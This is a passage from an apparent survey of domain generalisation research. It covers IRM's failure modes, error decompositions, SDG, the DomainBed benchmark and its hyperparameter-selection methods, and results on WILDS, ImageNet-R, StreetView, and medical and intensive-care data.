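| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM with the penalty at zero | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version selects this predictor because its training loss is lower than that of the truly invariant one. Adding more training domains in which colour is right more than 72% of the time doesn't change the result. Raising $\lambda$ makes things worse, because the solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor towards this one.

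All three predictors choose the class indicated by the shape, so they have the same accuracy, and their losses differ only because their confidence does. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a coloured-digit version, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. A network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the theory, showed the failure more clearly.

Sampling noise also limits how large $\lambda$ can be. In a version with three training domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the shape's error rate from 25% in each to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes for colour. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then had a penalty of exactly zero. A developer therefore needs a $\lambda$ large enough to remove colour but small enough to keep shape, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

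They also ask when exact invariance across the training domains extends to new ones. It may not extend even if the domains vary continuously with some underlying parameter, because the relation can change direction just beyond the training range. If the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, almost any two training domains are enough to guarantee that it extends. As with holomorphic functions, the guarantee depends on a strong smoothness assumption that can't be checked from the training domains.

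### Where trained networks go wrong

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to find out which part of a trained network causes its errors in a new domain. They keep its features fixed and fit new linear classifiers to them, using labels from the new domain. Let $e'_0$ be the trained network's error on the training domains and $e'_3$ its error on the new one. Between them come two errors on the new domain: $e'_1$ for the best classifier fitted to that domain alone, and $e'_2$ for the best classifier fitted to all the domains together. The total error is then

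$$e'_3=e'_0+(e'_1-e'_0)+(e'_2-e'_1)+(e'_3-e'_2)$$

| Part of the error | Name | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| $e'_0$ | Training set underfitting | The network hasn't learned the training domains |
| $e'_1-e'_0$ | Test set inseparability | The features don't separate the classes in the new domain |
| $e'_2-e'_1$ | Training-test misalignment | The features separate the classes, but differently in each domain |
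| $e'_3-e'_2$ | Classifier non-invariance | A good shared classifier exists, but training chose another |

They used a similar method to measure how well a linear classifier can use their features to tell the domains apart. Their version of Colored MNIST is harder than the original. Each domain has its own random colour for each of three digits, where a colour is a list of 50 numbers. An unseen domain therefore contains colours that never occurred in training.

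On this dataset, every algorithm, including ERM, produced features that were nearly indistinguishable across the training domains. But the unseen domain's features were still easy to distinguish from those of the training domains, and the error there was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% expected from guessing among three digits. A classifier fitted to the new domain could still separate the digits, so the features contained the necessary information. The errors came from misalignment between the features of the training and unseen domains, from the choice of classifier, or from both.

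The exception was a method that penalises any statistical dependence between the features and the domain, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With a strong enough penalty, it made the features invariant in the unseen domain too. The error then fell to 9%, but it stayed above 70% when the penalty was a tenth as strong.

For the networks that did well on Camelyon17, by contrast, inseparability was the largest part of the error at unseen hospitals, so even a new classifier couldn't have removed most of it. As training went on, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, and the features often became less useful at unseen ones. This happened with ERM too. Invariance across hospitals was not correlated with accuracy at a new one.

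Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using the Camelyon17 patches. The table shows the share of errors at the two hospitals left out of training.

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen pretrained features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
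| GroupDRO, frozen pretrained features | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| IRM, frozen pretrained features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

With the same frozen features, a classifier fitted to all the hospitals had an error of 6.2% at the test hospital, so ERM's choice of classifier added only about 1.5 percentage points of error. GroupDRO and IRM did not improve on ERM. Features that clearly distinguish the hospitals can therefore work well at a new one. But the comparison doesn't show that invariance caused the fully trained network's poor results, because the frozen network also had a different architecture and had been trained on ImageNet.

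### Penalties that raise the ordinary error

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) suggests a simpler reason why the penalties work less well than hoped. Error in a new domain equals training-domain error plus the gap between the two errors, so a penalty that shrinks the gap can still increase error in the new domain if it raises training-domain error by more. In published WILDS results, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine datasets, but ERM was more accurate in the new domains on seven of nine.

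Their remedy is to minimise the penalty only among models that already minimise the ordinary loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min L$$

A large network usually has many such solutions, so the method, called SDG (satisficing domain generalization), can still choose among them. In practice, it limits how far each training step may depart from the ordinary gradient of the loss. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the step number, so training approaches ERM towards the end.

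Sener and Koltun applied SDG to CORAL and tested it on seven WILDS datasets. The table shows scores on new domains, and higher is better. Scores can't be compared between rows because each dataset uses its own measure.

| Dataset | CORAL | CORAL with SDG | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue patches) | 59.5 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 17.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
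| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.0 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Py150 (program code) | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

SDG improved CORAL on every dataset and beat ERM on five of the seven. Sener and Koltun count six, but ERM is ahead by 0.1 on the Amazon reviews. The gains over ERM are mostly small. On Camelyon17 the lead is 4.9 points, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 6.4 across training runs, and the leads on FMoW and PovertyMap are also within the spread between runs. SDG is also slower, because it needs a separate gradient for each domain. One pass through Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19, so Sener and Koltun trained for fewer passes to keep the total time equal.

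The diagnosis fits some datasets better than others. On the molecules, CORAL scored only 18.4 in the training domains, compared with 27.8 for ERM, and SDG raised this to 28.3. On Camelyon17, where SDG helped most in the new domain, CORAL had no excess error for SDG to remove. CORAL scored 95.4% at the training hospitals, more than ERM's 93.2%, and SDG barely changed this, to 95.5%, so the gain of nearly 16 points at the new hospital must have another cause.

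SDG also can't help when a model has to give up accuracy in the training domains to do well elsewhere. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule is right 75% of the time in training and the colour rule 85%, so the constraint excludes the shape rule. Sener and Koltun acknowledge this limit but argue that it doesn't matter for the benchmarks they care about, because a single model could do well in all the domains, seen and unseen.

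## The DomainBed comparison and choosing settings without test data

Before 2020, researchers tested domain generalisation algorithms on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Published averages on PACS rose from 69.2% in 2017 to 87.8% in 2020, but these differences made it unclear how much of the rise came from better algorithms. For example, MLDG's published result on PACS in 2018 was 70.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the same algorithm with a larger network and their own tuning, it reached 84.9%. ERM reached 85.5% under the same conditions.

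Papers also differed in how they chose hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. Some relied on rules of thumb that nobody had studied closely. Others didn't explain their choice, so they may have used the test data to make it.

### One protocol for every algorithm

DomainBed tests all the algorithms with the same procedure. For the first version, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms, including ERM, on seven datasets. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 compares fourteen algorithms on the same datasets, using 58,000 networks.

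For each algorithm and each hidden domain, a random search draws 20 combinations of hyperparameters, and a selection method then picks one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time. Their error bars therefore include variation from the random search, which earlier work often ignored.

On the five datasets of natural images and artwork, every algorithm starts from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18. DomainBed also removes a source of leakage from Rotated MNIST by giving each domain its own digits. Earlier studies had rotated the same 1,000 digits to create every domain, so the test digits also appeared in the training data at other angles.

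A search of 20 trials tests some settings only a few times. It draws IRM's penalty weight uniformly on a log scale between 0.1 and 100,000, so only about three of the 20 trials use a weight above 10,000. IRM originally succeeded on Colored MNIST with a weight of about 91,000.

### Three ways to choose settings

In ordinary supervised learning, a developer sets aside part of the training data and keeps the settings that do best on it. For an unseen domain, both training and choosing settings require an assumption about how that domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete if its developers don't specify how to choose its settings.

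DomainBed includes three selection methods. Suppose sketches are the hidden domain of PACS, and the training domains are photographs, art and cartoons. DomainBed splits the data of each domain $i$ into a large part $D_i$ (80%) and a small part $V_i$ (20%). Let $f_h$ be the network trained with settings $h$ on the large parts of the $d$ training domains.

Training-domain validation picks the settings whose network is most accurate on the small parts of the training domains, pooled together:

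$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\ \text{acc}\big(f_h,\ V_1\cup\dots\cup V_d\big)$$

Choosing settings with held-out data from the training domains assumes that the unseen domain is similar to those domains, so that the settings that work best on new photographs, paintings and cartoons also work best on sketches.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task within the training domains. For each combination of settings it trains $d$ further networks, each without one of the domains, and tests each network on the domain it missed:

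$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\ \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{acc}\big(f_h^{(-i)},\ D_i\big)$$

Here $f_h^{(-i)}$ is the network trained without domain $i$. A final network is then trained on all $d$ domains with the chosen settings. This method assumes that the training domains and the unseen domain are drawn from the same distribution over domains, as in the original formulation by Blanchard and colleagues. For PACS, the average covers only three domains. Each extra network is also trained on two domains instead of three, so the method may favour settings that suit a smaller training set.

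Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, uses the small part of the hidden domain itself:

$$\hat h=\arg\max_h\ \text{acc}\big(f_h,\ V_{d+1}\big)$$

Oracle selection is not a fair test of domain generalisation because it requires labels from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. A developer who had labelled sketches could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use oracle selection only to estimate how much a better selection method could gain. They restrict it to the last checkpoint of each training run, so it can do worse than methods that don't use test-domain labels. In the first version, ERM scored 67.1% on Office-Home with oracle selection and 67.5% with training-domain validation.

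A weaker form of the same problem affects every benchmark. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarks for domain generalisation "contradictory", because researchers who repeatedly test their methods on the same hidden domain are using that domain to develop them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures the possible leakage as the gap between training-domain and oracle selection. The gap shrank when several domains were hidden at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

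### The averages

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in the first version of DomainBed.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
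| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No algorithm beat ERM by as much as one point under any selection method. The selection method made a bigger difference than the algorithm, since ERM's average varied by about five points from one selection method to another.

In the published version, ERM averaged 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.7% with the oracle. CORAL had the highest average under all three, at 67.5%, 65.0% and 69.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz again state that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection method, but in their own figures CORAL led by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, but a test with only three repetitions would miss most small gains.

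The order of the algorithms also changed between versions. In the first version, MMD had the highest average under two of the three selection methods. In the published version, it had the lowest average with training-domain validation, 63.3%, because its accuracy on DomainNet fell from 39.4% to 23.4% (standard error 9.5 points). The averages are therefore stronger evidence that ERM is competitive than they are for any ranking of the other algorithms.

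### What the averages hide

Each dataset counts equally towards the average, so one unusual dataset can determine how the methods rank. The next table compares ERM and IRM on four of the seven datasets, again using results from the first version.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
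| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |

With oracle selection, IRM's average over all seven datasets is slightly higher than ERM's. That lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and over the other six datasets ERM is ahead by 1.8 points. MMD also leads ERM under oracle selection only when Colored MNIST is included.

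IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST comes from the domain in which the link between colour and label is reversed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out that domain for testing and used oracle selection, IRM scored 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. With training-domain validation, every algorithm scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. The hyperparameter search for IRM had evidently produced some networks that largely ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them, because ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the two training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation has the same defect here, because colour predicts the label well in both of the domains it can hold out.

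Leave-one-domain-out also fails when the reversed domain is one of the two training domains. Suppose the other training domain is the one in which colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. A network that learns to use colour there is right only 10% of the time in the reversed domain, and one that learns the reversed link is right 20% of the time in the 80% domain. The average is 15%, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so the method favours settings that prevent learning. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy on the hidden 90% domain was 72.7% with training-domain validation and 46.0% with leave-one-domain-out.

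Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the gap between ERM's average with training-domain validation and its average with leave-one-domain-out. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle. The case against leave-one-domain-out is therefore much weaker on those six datasets than on all seven.

### What follows from the comparison

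Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that improving on ERM is impossible. They point out that nobody can prove a broad negative claim about an algorithm, because results always depend on the experimental setup. They also note that most of the algorithms behave like ERM under some hyperparameter settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. Similar scores may therefore mean that the hyperparameter search often settled on something close to ERM.

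One algorithm, RSC (representation self-challenging), had a published score above ERM's. RSC repeatedly discards the features that a network relies on most. Its published score on PACS was 87.8%, but in DomainBed it reached 85.2%, just below ERM. The original protocol may have favoured RSC, or 20 random trials may have missed its best settings, and the comparison isn't enough to determine which.

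In the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did well because of the larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more digits. They tested the first two for the published version. Using ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, which is more than any algorithm gained over ERM. Augmentation added only 0.5 points, but the networks may already have had most of its benefit from pretraining, which also used it.

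More tuning helped only when the selection method could identify the better networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the search for ERM on PACS with 100 trials instead of 20. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with oracle selection, but went from 85.5% to 85.2% with training-domain validation.

They also asked whether it is reasonable to expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. Nobody knows the highest accuracy that any method could reach on a hidden domain, so ERM's score might be close to the limit, or all the methods might be equally poor.

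DomainBed compares the algorithms and networks of 2020, and developers of later methods have reported higher scores on the same datasets. Choosing settings for an unseen domain is still a problem in work from 2025 and 2026.

### Whether holding out a training domain helps

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real task more closely than training-domain validation, so its weak results are surprising. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested whether a better rule for using the held-out domains would help. The study used the same pool of 64 hyperparameter combinations for every task and trained all the networks with ERM.

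Zaveri first measured the test accuracy of all 64 combinations on VLCS and Office-Home and used the results to design a rule. The rule keeps the 16 combinations with the highest training-domain validation accuracy. It then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\bar A-\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}(A_i-\bar A)^2}$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy on held-out training domain $i$ and $\bar A$ is the mean of these accuracies. The rule thus rewards settings that do well on average and about equally well on every held-out domain.

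The new rule was tested on two datasets not used to design it, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (computer-generated car interiors), which together provide 14 hidden domains. It beat training-domain validation on five of them and lost on nine. The mean difference was +0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. In all 14 cases the rule chose settings that scored better on the held-out training domains, as intended, but the improvement usually didn't carry over to the hidden domain.

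On VLCS and Office-Home, the combination chosen by training-domain validation was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the best of the 64, so better selection could have added little accuracy. The average gap was 2.1 points for the plain leave-one-domain-out average. The best combination beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so the pool did contain much worse options.

Random variation between training runs makes such small differences hard to measure. On Terra Incognita, accuracy with identical settings typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across random seeds. Zaveri also used a ResNet-18 with most layers frozen and trained it for only 200 steps, so a good selection rule might help more with longer training.

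*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reported a similar result for inputs that combine familiar attributes in new ways. Ordinary validation data usually led to better choices than a held-out combination of attributes, but accuracy still averaged 9.26% below that of oracle selection.

### How much a perfect choice would gain

Developers also have to choose when to stop training, and a better choice can produce a large gain. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In one set of tests the hidden domain was a different dataset, and in the other a different position of the phone on the body. Training-domain validation is also the usual choice in this field, according to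 *HAROOD* (2025), another benchmark for activity recognition.

Napoli and Borin combined changes to the training objective, the initial weights and the network's architecture. Within each training run, they compared the checkpoint that had the best validation accuracy in the training domains with the one that did best on the hidden domain. The table shows the average gain over plain ERM for configurations that used all three kinds of change.

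| Hidden domain | Gain with training-domain validation | Gain with the oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 2.3 points | 4.3 points | 53% |
| New phone position | 2.0 points | 7.6 points | 26% |

Training therefore produced better networks than the ones chosen by validation. But the oracle here could use the hidden domain's labels to pick the best of all the saved checkpoints, without DomainBed's limit. Some of its lead is probably luck, because the highest of many noisy accuracies tends to overestimate the true accuracy. Even a very good selection method without test labels might not recover all of that lead.

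In medical imaging, the size of the gap varies. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports six hyperparameter searches for networks that outline structures in medical images. In five, the settings that did best in validation were not the best on at least one test set from another source. The differences were small, however, and the validated choice was still the best on average across three sets of polyp images. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) found a gap of 6.4 points on average, and up to 10.6, although its selection methods could use unlabelled images from the test domain. That makes the task domain adaptation, which should be easier.

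### When validation can't rank the models

To be useful for choosing settings, validation accuracy only needs to rank models in roughly the same order as accuracy in the new domain. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems from biology and chemistry in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. They trained 48 networks per problem and measured the rank correlation between validation loss and loss on the shifted data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

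For molecular properties, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the test molecules had chemical structures that were new to the networks. For two protein-fitness problems, it was 0.01 and −0.10. In the second, the networks trained on the less fit half of the variants, and every test variant was fitter than any in training. The networks therefore had to extrapolate in their outputs, which no validation set from the training range could represent. The network that did best on the test variants was typically four times as wide as the one selected using validation data and had twice the learning rate.

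Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that validation must fail for some test domains. If two checkpoints disagree about an input, the test domain could consist of only that input, labelled with either checkpoint's answer. The training data are the same in both cases, as in the red pixel example, so no selection method that relies only on those data can always pick the better checkpoint. The proof allows any test domain, so it doesn't rule out methods that work for the domains that arise in practice.

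Researchers have looked for other signals in the trained network. One candidate is flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested several measures related to flatness, and none reliably improved selection where validation had failed. On one protein problem, their own measure reduced the error by choosing networks in which almost every unit was inactive. These networks gave nearly the same prediction for every variant, so they were useless for ranking proteins.

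Another candidate is calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. When Liu and colleagues selected by calibration error alone on Office-Home, they ended up with the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with an accuracy of around 2%. They therefore considered only checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, and chose among these by the quality of their probabilities. Over 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, the predicted probabilities in the hidden domain became somewhat more reliable, and accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50.

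## Results on other benchmarks and other kinds of shift

DomainBed contains only image datasets, and Colored MNIST is the only one in which the correct link between image and label changes with the domain. DomainBed's null result might therefore not hold for hospital records, sensor readings or text, or for shifts that mainly change how familiar features relate to the label. Since 2020, other researchers have tested the algorithms on all of these types of data and shift.

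### Data from real applications

Koh and colleagues built each WILDS dataset with several training domains and a domain label on every example, so that algorithms would have something to learn from. Even so, every existing method they tried was much less accurate in new domains than in familiar ones.

The next table gives the baseline results that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) list in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* for three of the WILDS datasets and for Waterbirds, the dataset with artificial backgrounds on which GroupDRO had done well. It also includes two of their own results for ERM with augmentation. The iWildCam score is the macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and weights rare and common species equally. The figures after ± show the spread between training runs.

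| Method | Camelyon17, new hospital | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 32.0 ± 1.5 | 34.8 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.9 |
| GroupDRO | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 30.8 ± 0.2 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| IRM | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 67.4 ± 5.2 |
| CORAL | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 79.4 ± 1.9 |
| ERM with augmentation | 82.0 ± 7.4 | 32.2 ± 1.2 | 34.8 ± 1.5 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
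| ERM with mixup | 91.8 ± 0.7 | 32.8 ± 1.4 | 36.8 ± 0.9 | 82.6 ± 2.5 |

On the three WILDS datasets, the only specialised algorithm to beat plain ERM was CORAL on iWildCam, by 0.8 points. GroupDRO's large gain on Waterbirds did not carry over to any of them. The mixup in the last row, which pairs images at random without using their domain labels, did at least as well as all three specialised algorithms on these datasets. The Camelyon17 results vary too much between runs to rank the first four methods, but the gain from mixup there is too large to be noise.

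A shortage of training domains probably doesn't explain these results. CORAL scored slightly below ERM on the Amazon dataset in WILDS, which has 2,586 domains, each a single reviewer with about 209 reviews on average. The molecule dataset has 120,084 domains, but they average fewer than four molecules each, which is too few to estimate a domain's distribution.

Liu and colleagues also trained 1,330 networks from seven pretrained starting points. Averaged over the starting points, ERM with augmentation scored 91.1% on Camelyon17, GroupDRO 91.4% and CORAL 90.3%. On FMoW the three were within half a point of one another. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO still clearly beat ERM with augmentation, by 88.0% to 82.5%. On DomainNet the best network reached 52.1%, and the best one trained with ERM reached 49.8%. Liu and colleagues recommend CORAL for large datasets of this kind. Better starting points removed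 most of the differences between algorithms.

### Changes of style, camera and country

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) asked whether any method improves accuracy under every kind of shift. They compared larger networks, pretraining on more data, self-attention (a component that relates distant parts of an image) and several kinds of data augmentation, but did not test domain generalisation algorithms.

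The table shows the error rates of ImageNet-trained networks on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions. Both test sets contain the same 200 classes.

| Network or training method | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
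| Self-attention | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

DeepAugment distorts images by altering the internal values of an autoencoder or similar network, and AugMix combines simple changes at random. Together they reduced the error on renditions by 10.7 points. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, had the highest error on both test sets, and the gap between them was the smallest only because it did so much worse on ordinary photographs.

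The augmentations that helped with renditions hardly helped with a change of country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView photographs of shop fronts. The 200,000 training photographs were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed one condition: the year, the camera or the country.

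The error roughly doubled on photographs from France with every augmentation the researchers tried, probably because French shop fronts differ in architecture and design, which distorting the texture of American ones can't imitate. They tested only augmentation on this data because they could keep each copy for just 30 days. They concluded that no method they evaluated consistently improves robustness.

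### Rankings under diversity and correlation shift

The shift to renditions and the shift to France both introduce new kinds of image. Other shifts change which labels go with familiar features. Ye and colleagues called the first type diversity shift and the second correlation shift, and asked whether the best algorithm also depends on the type of shift. They compared fifteen algorithms with ERM on four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift, using DomainBed's search procedure but a smaller network for most datasets.

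Each algorithm's ranking score is the sum of its scores on the individual datasets. An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise.

| Algorithm | Score, diversity shift | Mean accuracy, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Mean accuracy, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
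| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 73.0% |

RSC and MMD scored above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift, while VREx and GroupDRO did the opposite. No algorithm scored above ERM on both groups of datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have found so little improvement because an average over different kinds of shift can hide a gain on one of them.

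However, the reversal depends on small differences. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so an accuracy advantage of 0.1 points there counts as a full point in the score. MMD scored +2 by gaining 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points on three datasets and losing 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. Its mean accuracy under diversity shift is therefore below ERM's, even though its score is higher. Under correlation shift, its mean accuracy is above ERM's but its score is lower.

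The +1 scores for VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where VREx scored 56.3%, GroupDRO 32.5% and ERM 29.9%. On the two more realistic datasets with correlation shift, CelebA and NICO, both were within ERM's standard error. IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, 60.2%, but was 1.8 points below ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using labelled data from the test domain, so a developer without such data might not get even the gains on Colored MNIST.

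There is therefore good evidence that an algorithm's advantage on one dataset may disappear on another, but weaker evidence that each kind of shift has its own best algorithm.

### Pretraining and augmentation as competing methods

Wiles and colleagues dispute DomainBed's conclusion most directly. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets and concluded that there has been progress over ERM.

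"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" describes each image by a set of attributes, one of which is the label to predict. In a tissue patch, for example, one attribute is whether there is a tumour and another is the hospital. The paper assumes that the way attributes produce an image never changes, so every shift is a change in how often the attributes and their combinations occur. It studies three kinds of shift: spurious correlation, where two attributes are correlated only in training; low-data drift, where some attribute values are rare in training; and unseen data shift, where some values are absent from training.

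For an attribute $a$ other than the label, unseen data shift means that some value $v$ satisfies

$$p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0,\qquad p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$$

and that at least two other values of $a$ occur in training. The second condition gives the model a chance to learn that the attribute is irrelevant. A model that has seen red and blue hearts can learn to ignore colour before it has to recognise a green one, but a model that has seen only red shapes cannot. If the attribute is the hospital, this is domain generalisation with at least two training domains.

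Under unseen data shift, pretraining on ImageNet and the standard ImageNet augmentations most consistently ranked well. DANN and CycleGAN also did well. CycleGAN is a network that learns to convert an image from one attribute value to another, such as from one hospital's stain to another's. But the best method varied between datasets. Pretraining was best on the artificial datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a different network on iWildCam.

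Augmentation helped only when it matched how the images varied. Random colour changes were essential on two artificial datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where Liu and colleagues' augmentation, which combines several kinds of change, raised accuracy by 11 points. A general rule to use augmentation is therefore too vague to be reliable.

The difficulty also depended on which attribute served as the label. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method perfectly predicted the colour of shapes that were absent from training, but not all of them could predict the shape when the colours were new. The images and attributes were the same in both cases, so how hard it is to generalise depends on the task as well as the dataset.

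Wiles and colleagues found progress, which they present as a disagreement with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, but the two studies used different baselines. Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining and augmentation as methods and measured their gains over ERM without either. On natural images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used both with every algorithm, including ERM, and measured how much the specialised algorithms added. Their baseline therefore already included any improvement from pretraining, which Wiles and colleagues would count as a gain.

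The studies largely agree that the specialised algorithms help little. Wiles and colleagues found that they offer "limited performance improvement" and are rarely much better than simple augmentation. Their conclusion is a little more favourable than DomainBed's, because DANN helped in some settings with rare or unseen attribute values. Whether there has been progress depends mostly on whether progress means building models that cope with new domains or making better use of domain labels during training.

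### Patients, ships and the weather

Images might also be a special case, because pretraining and augmentation work so well on them. If these techniques already give ERM most of the available benefit, the specialised algorithms might do better on data for which neither exists.

Zhang and colleagues tested this partly with intensive care records from 30,680 patients, using regions of the United States as the domains. The models predicted from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient would die in hospital. With the South as the hidden region, ERM had an AUC of 0.879, slightly higher than the 0.852 of a network trained on southern patients, so there was no loss of accuracy for an algorithm to prevent. On these data, raising the weight of the invariance penalties could make the predictions significantly worse.

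Their other test used chest X-rays, where the new domain did cause a drop. They trained on two American datasets, used a third for validation and tested on PadChest, the only dataset from outside the United States. In detecting eight conditions at once, ERM reached an AUC of 0.862, and the seven other algorithms reached between 0.794 and 0.857. A network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.894. For pneumonia alone, CORAL had an AUC of 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.053. When they chose the settings another way, GroupDRO beat ERM by 0.015 on the eight conditions.

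Zhang and colleagues then added an artificial spurious feature to the intensive care records. The feature was a copy of the outcome, but wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. The AUC of ERM fell to 0.305, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best algorithm reached only 0.400.

Better model selection had a far larger effect. When the researchers chose settings using a validation region in which the copy was wrong half the time, ERM's AUC rose to 0.678, and the best algorithm, IRM, reached 0.733. Such a region would be hard to find in practice, because choosing it requires knowing in advance how the correlation will change.

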